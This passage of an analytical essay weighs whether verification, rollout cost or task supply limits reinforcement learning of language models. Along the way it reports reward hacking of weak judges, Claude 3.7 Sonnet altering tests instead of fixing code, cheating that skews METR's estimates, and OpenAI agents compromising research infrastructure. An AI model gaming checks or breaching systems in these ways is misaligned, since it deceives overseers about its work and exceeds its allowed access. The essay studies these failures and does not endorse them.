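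Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three models on an independent panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

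The rise alone doesn't prove exploitation, because random mistakes make up a larger share of whatever is new once real improvement slows. But with the weak judge, the training score also kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, which random mistakes wouldn't cause. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

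Before training, the weak judge seemed usable. On the original model's medical answers, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If 30% of the criteria were truly met, that gives a false positive rate of about 15%, a false negative rate of about 23% and a J of about 0.63. Random errors of that size would have slowed training without reversing it. These results come from single runs with fairly small models, though repeating the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion weights gave the same pattern.

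For leading commercial models, the evidence of exploiting weak verifiers comes mostly from tests after training. Patel and AJ (2025) recount in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes altered software tests instead of fixing the code. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

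Even for a careful evaluator like METR, the treatment of cheating can change the estimate by a factor of 24, though METR doesn't regard the figures as robust. The difference doesn't establish how often the model cheated during training or what it learned from training. But it suggests that a training run that counts every pass as a success may be rewarding a good deal of cheating.

### Whether better graders can keep up

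Barber and Denain report that models had become less prone to exploiting graders over the year before early 2026, although robustness against such exploitation remained their interviewees' top priority. According to Patel and AJ, Anthropic substantially reduced the problem in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer scoring and active monitoring.

Closing a loophole once also protects every later run on that task, whereas a developer must pay for extra attempts in every run to average out random errors. Finding a loophole can take little work. In the two-strategy example, about 2.5% of the attempts that pass at the start use the exploit, so a person who read 100 passing attempts would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model used the exploit in only 0.1% of all attempts, that chance would drop to 22%. The reader would also have to recognise the exploit, which is easy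 when an attempt is empty and hard when it is a plausible legal opinion with an invented premise.

General defences help less than specific repairs. Yang and colleagues randomly left out part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always brought a reward. When they dropped about half the criteria, the decline on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong judge wrongly credited only about a seventh as many criteria as the weak one. It still made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion. Their other remedy is to stop training in time, using a measure that compares the probability the model assigns to a given answer with and without the rubric in view. This measure peaked at about the same point as the panel's score. Stopping there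 prevents the damage, but the developer then can't benefit from more attempts until someone improves the verifier.

No public source measures how often leading models exploit their verifiers during training, or how much computing goes into reinforcing those exploits. The improvement reported since 2025 is also hard to interpret, because fewer detected cases could mean either that models exploit their verifiers less or that they do so in ways that are harder to detect. When a developer penalises the exploits that its monitors detect, the monitors become part of the verifier, and the exploits they miss remain. Distinguishing the two explanations would require re-examining a random sample of passing attempts with a method that played no part in training, and no leading company has published a figure from such a check.

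## How much cheaper a useful attempt can become

Whether the cost of attempts is a lasting limit or an engineering problem depends on the cost of a useful attempt, meaning one the model can learn from. With pass/fail scores and GRPO, an attempt is useful only if its group contains both passes and failures, so:

cost of a useful attempt = cost of an attempt ÷ share of attempts that are useful

In the coding run where the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt, at most 45% of the attempts were useful, so the cost per useful attempt was at least 2.2 times the cost of an average attempt. A developer can lower this cost by generating attempts more cheaply, making fewer useless ones, or using a more detailed score than pass or fail.

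The published gains are hard to combine. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* compares 80 methods, and only 12 of them report reducing both the compute per attempt and the number of attempts needed. Both matter because a method that doubles generation speed saves nothing if the model needs twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

### Generating attempts faster

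Asynchronous training, in which generation continues while the weights update, removes much of the waiting for slow attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, describe the version that the Chinese company Meituan uses:

1. The generator starts more attempts than the next update needs.
2. As soon as enough attempts have finished, the trainer updates the weights.
3. Most of the generator's chips load the new weights and start new attempts. The others keep the old weights and finish the long attempts.
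4. The late attempts go into a later update. If the oldest ones fall too many versions behind, the system waits for them.

With a 32-billion-weight model on 128 GPUs, this system processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as one in which the trainer waits for every attempt. On 64 GPUs, the trainer's waiting time fell from 14.9 minutes per step to 1.8, but the whole step became only 1.56 times faster, because much of the generation still had to be done and now ran during the update. Meituan reports overall gains of two to four times in its own large runs. A survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners says that PipelineRL, a ServiceNow system that swaps in new weights mid-attempt, roughly doubled the speed of learning.

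A developer who already trains asynchronously has most of this gain. Meituan's system processed only 11% to 17% more tokens per second than another asynchronous method.

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the model in training checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The rejection rule ensures that each possible text is exactly as likely as if the model in training had generated every token itself, so the method doesn't change the distribution of texts the model learns from.

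Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested this on a model with 8 billion weights. With three guesses at a time, each pass produced 3.3 tokens on average, and generation became about 1.8 times faster. The whole training step sped up less, from 151 seconds to 108, or 1.41 times. If generation takes a share R of each step and becomes α times faster, then:

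speed-up of the whole step = 1 ÷ (R ÷ α + 1 − R)

Generation took 66% of the step here, so even instantaneous generation would have made the step only about three times faster. Longer guesses didn't help. With seven guesses, each pass produced 5.1 tokens, but the extra checking reduced the generation speedup to 1.2 times. On a model that already reasoned at length, generation was slower with seven guesses than with none.

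Gains from different methods also don't multiply. When Iso and colleagues added speculative decoding to asynchronous training, each training step became only 1.24 times faster, because most of the generation already overlapped with training. Larger gains are possible when generation takes up more of the step. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, reports that speculative decoding doubled generation speed in large runs and made overall training 1.7 times faster.

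Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 saves time because the chip has less data to move. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, measured generation 10% to 20% faster for a model with 8 billion weights and 30% to 50% faster for one with 30 billion. But rounding widens the mismatch between the generator's token probabilities and the trainer's. Accuracy fell noticeably until they weighted each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2, to correct the mismatch. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) notes that using 8 bits in the trainer as well reduces the mismatch and makes training more stable.

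### The price of outdated attempts

In asynchronous training, the model learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself. In Meituan's tests, a system that allowed attempts up to three versions old learned somewhat more slowly per step than one that allowed a single version.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured when outdated attempts cause training to collapse, with a sudden, severe drop in the average score. They found that the largest safe learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes of the generator's weights. A developer who refreshes the generator every eight updates instead of every four therefore has to roughly halve the learning rate. Each update then moves the weights about half as far, which could cancel out a doubling of speed. Lowering the learning rate somewhat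 may only postpone the collapse, so a run can appear stable for a long time before it fails.

These results come from plain GRPO on small models, without any correction for outdated attempts. Such corrections can help a great deal. *GAC* (2026) used one to train a model with 8 billion weights on attempts that were 16 updates old. The model averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning tests, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh attempts, while other methods scored four to five points lower.

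Outdated attempts cause another problem when the model acts in an environment. In one coding run by Chen and colleagues, the system paused slow attempts and resumed them after an update. The new version of the model then had to continue from a code repository containing the old version's half-finished edits, which the new version might never have made. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate.

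Asynchronous training can also favour work that finishes quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a small model to write machine-learning programs. Fast programs completed more attempts in the same time, so they influenced the weights more. On one task, the model converged on a program that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored 0.65. Weighting each update by the program's running time improved the best solutions by about 4% on average.

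### Making fewer useless attempts

GRPO learns most from tasks that the model solves about half the time. In a large group, the strength of the update is roughly proportional to √(s(1 − s)), where s is the pass rate. The square root is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% and 0.14 at 2%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that a pass rate of 50% also makes a group least likely to have identical scores.

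The obvious approach is to generate full groups for extra tasks and drop those with identical scores. This gives the trainer a better batch, but the developer has already paid for the attempts it discards. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, test each task first:

1. For each update, the system draws three times as many tasks as it needs and makes a few trial attempts at each.
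2. It sets aside tasks on which more than 75% or fewer than 12.5% of the trial attempts pass.
3. It makes the rest of the group's attempts only at the tasks that remain.

With groups of 64 or 128 attempts, ordinary GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many attempts as the selection method to reach the same accuracy on mathematics, but with groups of 16 it needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many. The trial attempts explain the difference. With groups of 16, a GRPO update on 128 tasks takes 2,048 attempts. The selection method makes eight trial attempts at each of 384 tasks and eight more at each of the 128 it selects, for a total of 4,096. It therefore has to halve the number of updates to use no more attempts than GRPO. With the larger groups, the trial stage adds only 50% to the number of attempts per update. Since most developers use groups of 8 or 16, the smaller saving is probably more typical.

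DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops groups after their attempts have been made, needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many attempts as the trial-stage method in the settings where it reached the target at all. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives extra attempts to tasks whose first scores vary most. It reports that this method used attempts 2.77 times as efficiently as GRPO with groups of 32.

Choosing tasks near a 50% pass rate excludes those the model almost never solves, which a developer may want it to learn. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* partly addresses this by starting new attempts from partway through earlier ones, which can raise the pass rate on a hard task or lower it on an easy one. For a hard task, though, the system first needs an attempt that made some progress.

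Developers can also stop attempts that seem hopeless. In the household experiments in *Selective Rollout*, an average of 42% of groups had identical scores, so recognising all of them in advance would make training at most 1.7 times as efficient. The paper's method decides after ten actions, before most successful attempts have finished. Among the groups it allowed to continue, 37% still had identical scores, so it probably missed most of the useless groups.

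*ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates single attempts instead of groups. It uses the probabilities the model has already computed to estimate how far an attempt has gone wrong. If the estimate is bad enough, it stops the attempt and counts it as a failure. A model with 7 billion weights scored 46.3% on the 2024 AIME problems with this method and 45.3% without it, so stopping early did not visibly lower the score.

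Stopping attempts merely because they are slow is risky, since Hu and colleagues argue that the longest attempts are often the most valuable. *TAILROLL* (2026) stops a slow attempt only when its group already has enough finished ones, and limits how many it stops. With limits of 2% and 5%, training scores were slightly higher than without stopping, though each setting had only one short run. More aggressive stopping lowered the score in another test, possibly because it removed long attempts that the model could still have learned from.

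### Getting more from each attempt

Faster generation gives the developer more pass/fail scores for the same money, and better selection brings each score closer to its maximum of one bit of information. Getting more than one bit from an attempt requires a different kind of score. The table shows rough upper limits for an attempt of 84,000 tokens and 28 turns, the averages in *Interlock*, on a task with a pass rate of 10%.

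| Remedy | Most bits per attempt | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster generation | 0.47, at a lower price | Better software and tolerance for outdated attempts |
| Switching to tasks with a 50% pass rate | 1 | A supply of suitable tasks |
| Partial credit with eight equally likely levels | 3 | A verifier that recognises progress |
| A pass or fail for each turn | 28 | A verifier that can judge every turn |
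| Written feedback of 100 tokens | about 300 | A critic that understands what went wrong |
| A teacher's score for every token | thousands | A stronger model, or one with extra information |

The figure for written feedback uses Ord's 3 bits per token. His caveat that a model may learn much less applies to the whole table.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang gave partial credit to programs that crashed before producing a result, as many of their model's programs did. An ordinary verifier would give the same score to a program that failed to load its data and one that failed only when saving its answer. To tell such programs apart, a second copy of the model inserted up to seven messages, such as "loaded data", into each one. A program that crashed scored −10, plus 0.1 for each message it had printed. A program that produced valid predictions received its real score, usually between −1 and 1. Across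 12 tasks, the best solutions from training with partial credit were on average 22% better than the best from training without it.

The design had to prevent the model from earning points just by printing the messages. The copy that inserted them was frozen, so training couldn't teach it to give extra credit, and all seven messages together raised the score only to −9.3, far below that of a working program. The messages show only how far a program ran, not whether its method was sensible, so a developer who wants to give partial credit for good judgement needs a more capable verifier.

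The same study tried a simple form of written feedback. In half of the training prompts, the model saw an earlier program and its output, including the accuracy it had reached, and had to improve the program. This improved results on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 8%, although part of the gain may come from giving the model a second try at test time. The method worked poorly when the earlier program had crashed, because the small model was bad at finding its own errors. Written feedback on crashes therefore has to come from a person or a stronger model.

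Scoring parts of an attempt can reduce waste and shorten attempts. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a teacher model studied earlier coding attempts whose results were known and wrote a rubric for each task. During training, every attempt stopped partway, and the unfinished work was scored with the rubric. A model with 9 billion weights solved 51.6% of problems from SWE-bench Verified after this training, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Training used 52.7% fewer tokens, but this figure excludes the earlier attempts and the writing of the rubrics. The saving also depends on the rubrics staying accurate while the model learns to satisfy them. More detailed scores aren't always worthwhile, as Wilhelm and Kao found with step-by-step grading in mathematics.

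On-policy distillation provides the densest signal. The model makes an attempt as usual, and a stronger model, the teacher, reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The score for a token is then:

log₂(teacher's probability ÷ model's probability)

If the model gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −3.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the model gave it 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%, the score is +1.6, and training makes it more likely. The method can therefore locate an error within a long attempt, and it gives a signal even when every attempt in a group fails. The teacher only has to read the attempt, which is much faster than writing one.

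Distillation may remove much of the generation cost for small models, because a company can use its best large model as the teacher. The company still had to pay to train that teacher, and its strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from. A copy of the strongest model can act as the teacher if it sees the correct answer while it scores each attempt, but someone has to supply that answer. The company can also train several specialists and combine their skills in one model, but each specialist first needs its own reinforcement learning. Distillation for frontier models therefore still requires either reliable answers or large numbers of attempts.

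### Whether the cost is rising or falling

The cost of a useful attempt at a task of fixed difficulty is almost certainly falling, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a fixed level of ability drops five- to tenfold each year.

For tasks at the limit of what the best models can do, the trend is much less clear, because developers keep moving to longer tasks. Mechanize's forecast of fivefold yearly growth in attempt length looks too high next to *Interlock*'s average, but the two figures cover different tasks. The price of a token from a leading model may not be falling much. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4 in 2025, and Anthropic charged the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. These are only two models from two companies, and the prices include profit. A newer model at the same price can also do more with each token.

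The table combines these factors for one year. The inputs are guesses based on the evidence above. Token prices already reflect faster decoding and lower precision, so the third row covers only asynchronous training and better selection of attempts.

| Change over one year | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of an attempt | × 1.5 | × 3 | × 5 |
| Price of a token from a leading model | ÷ 2 | ÷ 1.5 | no change |
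| Savings in training | ÷ 2 | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 1.2 |
| Cost of a useful attempt | × 0.4 | × 1.3 | × 4.2 |

In the middle case, the cost of a useful attempt rises by about a third, but a fall of 60% and a fourfold increase are both plausible. A rise looks somewhat more likely than a fall, perhaps twice as likely. The calculation leaves out the cost of running environments and the extra chip time that each token takes in a long attempt, both of which would raise the estimate. It also leaves out richer scores, which could lower the estimate a lot if they work on the hardest tasks.

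The savings in the third row are mostly one-time. Attempts can keep getting longer, so once a developer has stopped waiting for slow attempts and filtered out the useless groups, the cost of a useful attempt falls only if token prices drop faster than attempts lengthen, or if better verifiers let the model learn more from each attempt.

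## What evidence would show which limit binds

Lower generation cost helps only if the model can learn from the extra attempts, so a forecast of that cost can't show which limit binds. But the three views imply different results that researchers could observe.

| Observation | If reliable checking is the limit | If the cost of attempts is the limit | If good tasks are the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
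| Doubling the attempts, compared with spending the same money on the verifier | The verifier brings the larger gain, and extra attempts may do harm | Extra attempts bring the larger gain | Both bring less than spending the money on new tasks |
| Gap in progress between easily and poorly checked domains | Large, even for tasks of equal length with equal training | Small for tasks of equal length | Small for domains with equally many good tasks |
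| Direction of spending | Towards graders, audits and expert review | Towards chips and faster generation | Towards environments and people who write tasks |
| Sudden fall in compute prices | Fast gains where checking is sound, more reward hacking elsewhere | Fast gains everywhere, most of all on long tasks | A short burst of progress, then higher prices for tasks |

Comparing the gain from extra attempts with the gain from a better verifier measures the binding limit directly. Companies could run this comparison, but there is no public sign that any has. Most of the public argument therefore relies on the gap between domains.

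### Progress in mathematics and in research

Mathematics has seen some of the fastest measured progress. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5% when the problems came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected the set in between, reducing it from 50 problems to 43, but the correction explains little of the rise. Across FrontierMath as a whole, 42% of the problems were faulty. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones.

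The rise fits the claim that checkable work improves fastest, but checkability can't explain its timing, because a program could check the answers just as well in July 2025 as in September 2026. Something else changed in those fourteen months, such as the amount of training, the supply of problems or the quality of the pre-trained models. Reliable checking may have been necessary, but it probably wasn't the binding limit in mathematics.

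In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that no program can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a table of data has drifted from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

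The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did nearly all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and they responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when the researchers repeated one of the projects with it.

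This failure is consistent with all three views. Each Claude agent used roughly $1,000 to $1,200 of its $3,000, so a group of 16 such attempts would cost $16,000 to $20,000 in model use alone and take most of a week. An expert needs days to grade one paper. Suitable tasks are also scarce, since each requires an unpublished paper and authors willing to review the result. The unspent money suggests that a larger budget wouldn't have helped these agents write a better paper, but we can't tell from it whether more attempts during training would have taught them to.

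The agents also had automated reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning, but they can't tell whether this reviewer can recognise quality or would reject any paper. A reviewer that rejects every paper has a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%, so its J is zero. Testing the agents' reviewer on a few dozen unpublished papers of known quality, some good and some bad, would distinguish the two cases and cost far less than a training run.

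OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) charts how often coding agents completed tasks that the company's researchers gave them in their everyday work. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads the chart as showing that agents reached 80% success without human help only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and that this length stayed flat from January to July. OpenAI wrote that success rates generally rose over the same months for tasks of several lengths.

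Both readings can be right, since agents are getting better at long research tasks but are dependable only on short ones. Agents completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without help, only six points above the 80% mark. If short tasks sometimes fail because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time can stay flat while success on long tasks climbs. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that some of this rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, allows for unclear requests and tool errors in the newer data and still estimates that the task length at 80% success is only 16 minutes,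 and nine minutes at Google.

The breakdown by type of work doesn't fit well with the view that checking is the limit. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a 69% success rate for communication. Tests can check code for correctness and speed. Status reports are harder to check, yet agents did better on them. The scoring may explain part of this. OpenAI used an AI classifier in September to decide which tasks had succeeded, and if it used a similar one in November, the classifier may have passed flawed but fluent explanations more often than code that crashed.

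The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports that agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluation. These environments are the scarce resource according to the third view, and at that success rate AI models still need a lot of human help to build them.

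### Whether persuasion counts as checkable

AI is very good at persuasion, which has no answer key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people changed participants' views on policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

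Persuasion is easier to check than most writing under Wei's first condition, objective truth. If the aim is to change someone's mind, that person's rating is close to a direct measure of success. A legal opinion, by contrast, can convince a judge model and still be wrong. The participant's rating is also continuous, as Wei's fifth condition requires.

Persuasion does worse on noise, speed and scale. The study's margins of error imply that the shift from a single conversation varies by roughly 20 points around its average. A developer would need about 250 conversations with each of two versions of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. The median conversation took 14 minutes, so scoring 5.3 million attempts, as many as the R1-Zero run made, would take about 1.2 million hours of participants' time. At the £12 an hour the study paid its ordinary persuaders,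 that would cost about £15 million, or £2.80 per attempt, whereas R1-Zero's attempts cost about 4 cents each.

A developer can check how persuasive a reply is by averaging its effect over enough people, but this is slow and expensive. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. To do this, it needs a quick way to predict which reply will persuade. A developer could also use such a predictor as a cheap verifier during training, but the model could learn to exploit its errors.

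The experiments are weaker evidence about training than they first appear, because the researchers prompted commercial models to argue with information and the results don't show how the models acquired that skill. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the debaters' speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, so much of its advantage came from supplying more information faster. Karpathy also allows for skills that carry over from other training, so AI can excel at persuasion without contradicting his thesis.

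### Why comparisons between domains mislead

Few benchmarks cover work that is hard to check. This shortage weakened Wei's evidence, and it also distorts comparisons between domains. Naam makes the same complaint about charts of task length. Expert grading avoids this problem, and models have done well under it on work without answer keys. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or a slide deck. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional about 71% of the time, but note that the tasks are skewed towards unusually specific digital work.

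Domains also differ in how much training they have received. Coding environments are in the greatest demand, according to Kourabi and Patel, while spending on fields such as music, photography and design has picked up more recently. Tasks also differ in length. A FrontierMath attempt ends with a single answer that a program can check, while each agent in the research experiment worked for days on a paper.

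Fields that lack verifiers often lack tasks too. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work, and that simulations can't fill the gap. One of its reasons is that automated researchers couldn't judge success at work they don't yet understand. If so, slow progress in a field without verifiers is evidence for both views, because the field will usually be short of tasks as well.

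A fairer comparison would match tasks on length, training compute and number of examples. In software, for example, fixing a bug and designing a clear interface can take a programmer the same time, but tests cover the fix much better than the design. If a model improved much more at fixing bugs after equal training on both, that would be good evidence that verifiability is the limit.

### What spending and the training pauses reveal

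Spending is hard to interpret because companies are buying both more chips and more data. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of OpenAI's gains to reinforcement learning and other post-training, because its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o. Over that period OpenAI used more chips and bought large amounts of data, so the gains could have come from either.

Anthropic's purchases are somewhat more informative. It is often the first customer of new environment companies and sometimes advises them on how to build environments. Kourabi and Patel think it wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. If Anthropic needed only more chips, it would have little reason to help build an industry of task makers. This is only modest evidence for the third view, because the company may simply want to pay less.

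A survey could measure the trade-off more directly. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A company could ask how much compute a team would give up for error-free tests, or for twice as many good tasks. The answers would be opinions, but from people who have seen the unpublished runs.

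Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic, which found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration in late 2025. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic must have found ways to get more from each unit of compute, possibly including attempts that use less compute or are more useful. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a simple shortage of chips as the limit than against the compute needed for each useful attempt. It also relies on private data and on Anthropic's own index of ability. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

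In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some training because of safety concerns. OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in an incident that also involved a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that supplies training runs with isolated copies of software, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in September.

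None of these pauses came from a lack of verifiers, chips or tasks, but all of them can distort a chart of monthly progress. Someone who didn't know about them might blame a slowdown on unreliable scoring or expensive attempts. The developer may also resume training with different costs and a different verifier, because stricter isolation may make environments more expensive to run and closer monitoring may catch more reward hacking.

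The restrictions also created a small natural experiment, the reverse of a fall in compute prices. On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further limits on Astra, and in the following week the GPUs allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that total allocation in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, so compute was still valuable to them. But the figures don't measure how much the other models improved, so they can't establish that compute was the binding limit.

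### Spending the same money in three ways

The most direct test would compare otherwise identical runs that spend the same extra sum on attempts, verifiers or tasks. Suppose a developer has 1,000 software tasks that cost $1,000 each and would each take a person several hours. The baseline run makes 320 attempts per task at $2.50 each, or $800,000 in total. All prices are illustrative. The table shows how much more than the baseline each of nine runs would cost, given its number of attempts and the money spent on repairing the tests.

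| Attempts per task | Tests as bought | $800 of repairs per task | $1,600 of repairs per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 320 | baseline | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 640 | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $2.4 million |
| 960 | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |

Runs with the same figure cost the same and differ only in how they divide the money. With an extra $1.6 million, the developer can triple the attempts, double them and make moderate repairs to the tests, or only make thorough repairs. If tripling the attempts gives the best model, the cost of attempts is a tighter limit than checking. If thorough repairs give the best model, checking is the tighter limit. The grid would also show whether extra attempts improve the model more when the tests are better.

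A tenth run would test the third view. It would use $800,000 to add 800 new tasks of the same quality and spread the original 320,000 attempts over all 1,800 tasks, about 178 for each. If this run beat both grid runs that add $800,000, good tasks would be the tightest limit at that budget. A developer that expects to use the repairs and new tasks in five runs should charge only a fifth of their price to each run, which would make both cheaper relative to extra attempts.

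The model should be close to the best available, because a small one would fail every attempt at most long tasks. The final scores should also be checked independently of the verifier used in training. Engineers could review solutions to held-out tasks without knowing which run produced each one, with the help of tests not used in training. At pass rates near 50%, about 400 held-out tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two runs, and about 1,600 would give the same chance of detecting a five-point difference.

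With three repeats of each run, the attempts, tasks and repairs would cost about $49 million, excluding engineers' time. That is about 1.2% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and development compute in 2025. A smaller version, with only the baseline and the three ways of adding $800,000, would cost about $15 million. For tasks without tests, developers could adapt the design by paying for better judges instead of test repairs. For research tasks, experts could grade the final papers, as the original authors did for Kirgis and colleagues. Expert grading is too slow for training but manageable for a final comparison.

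Existing studies fill parts of the grid, mostly with small models and always with short tasks.

| Study | Verifiers compared | Attempts | Models and tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khatri and colleagues | Exact checking only | Runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours | Mainly 8 billion weights; mathematics |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | 36 combinations of artificial error rates | Groups of 8, 16 and 32 | Up to 1.5 billion weights; school arithmetic |
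| Wilhelm and Kao | Five kinds of scoring | Two per task, within a fixed compute budget | Small models; mathematics |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A weak and a strong judge | Progress measured every 25 steps | Up to 32 billion weights; medicine and science |
| Zhu and Kang | Original and corrected tasks | About 160 per task | 32 to 685 billion weights; database queries |

Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to showing how the value of extra attempts depends on the verifier, since further training eventually hurt only the model with the weak judge. But they didn't put the money saved on scoring back into that model's run, so the comparison wasn't at equal cost. Zhu and Kang kept the number of attempts fixed. None of the five studies compares spending on extra attempts or a better verifier with buying more tasks.

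## Who gains under each limit

The binding limit also affects who profits from reinforcement learning. Owners of a scarce input can charge more for it, and companies that own only plentiful inputs lose bargaining power. The table shows the expected effect on each group. "Checking" here includes tasks and environments, because companies usually buy them together with a verifier.

| Group | If checking is the limit | If generation is the limit | If both are |
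| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest labs | Extra chips help less; experts cost more | Gain most | Gain most, since they can buy both |
| Smaller and open-weight labs | Can compete in one field or with shared tasks | Fall behind unless they copy | Depend on copying |
| Chinese labs | Gain while they can buy American data | Lose most from export controls | Data purchases help only as far as chips allow |
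| Chip and cloud suppliers | Slower growth in training demand | Gain | Gain as tasks improve |
| Sellers of environments | Gain | Sell fewer tasks | Gain while labs can afford the attempts |
| Domain experts | More work | Less work | Work on the hardest tasks |
| Product companies with outcome data | Gain | Gain little | Need a partner with chips |
| Academics | Can do useful work cheaply | Can't test ideas at scale | Can find faults but not test repairs at scale |

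### The largest labs

Large labs spend far more on chips than on tasks. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion or more that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments in a year with a projected $19 billion or so for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Claw Times gives roughly $30 billion for 2026 and $121 billion for 2028, but it is a third-hand source on investor documents that The Wall Street Journal described, and its figures may not cover the same spending.

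Estimates for training data as a whole are rougher. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, puts the labs' spending in 2025 at over $10 billion, nearly all of it by five or so companies. Mercor, one of the largest sellers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI was earning close to $1 billion a year. Together, the two sellers' revenues account for at most about a sixth of the $10 billion, so either the rest went to other sellers and in-house teams or the estimate is too high.

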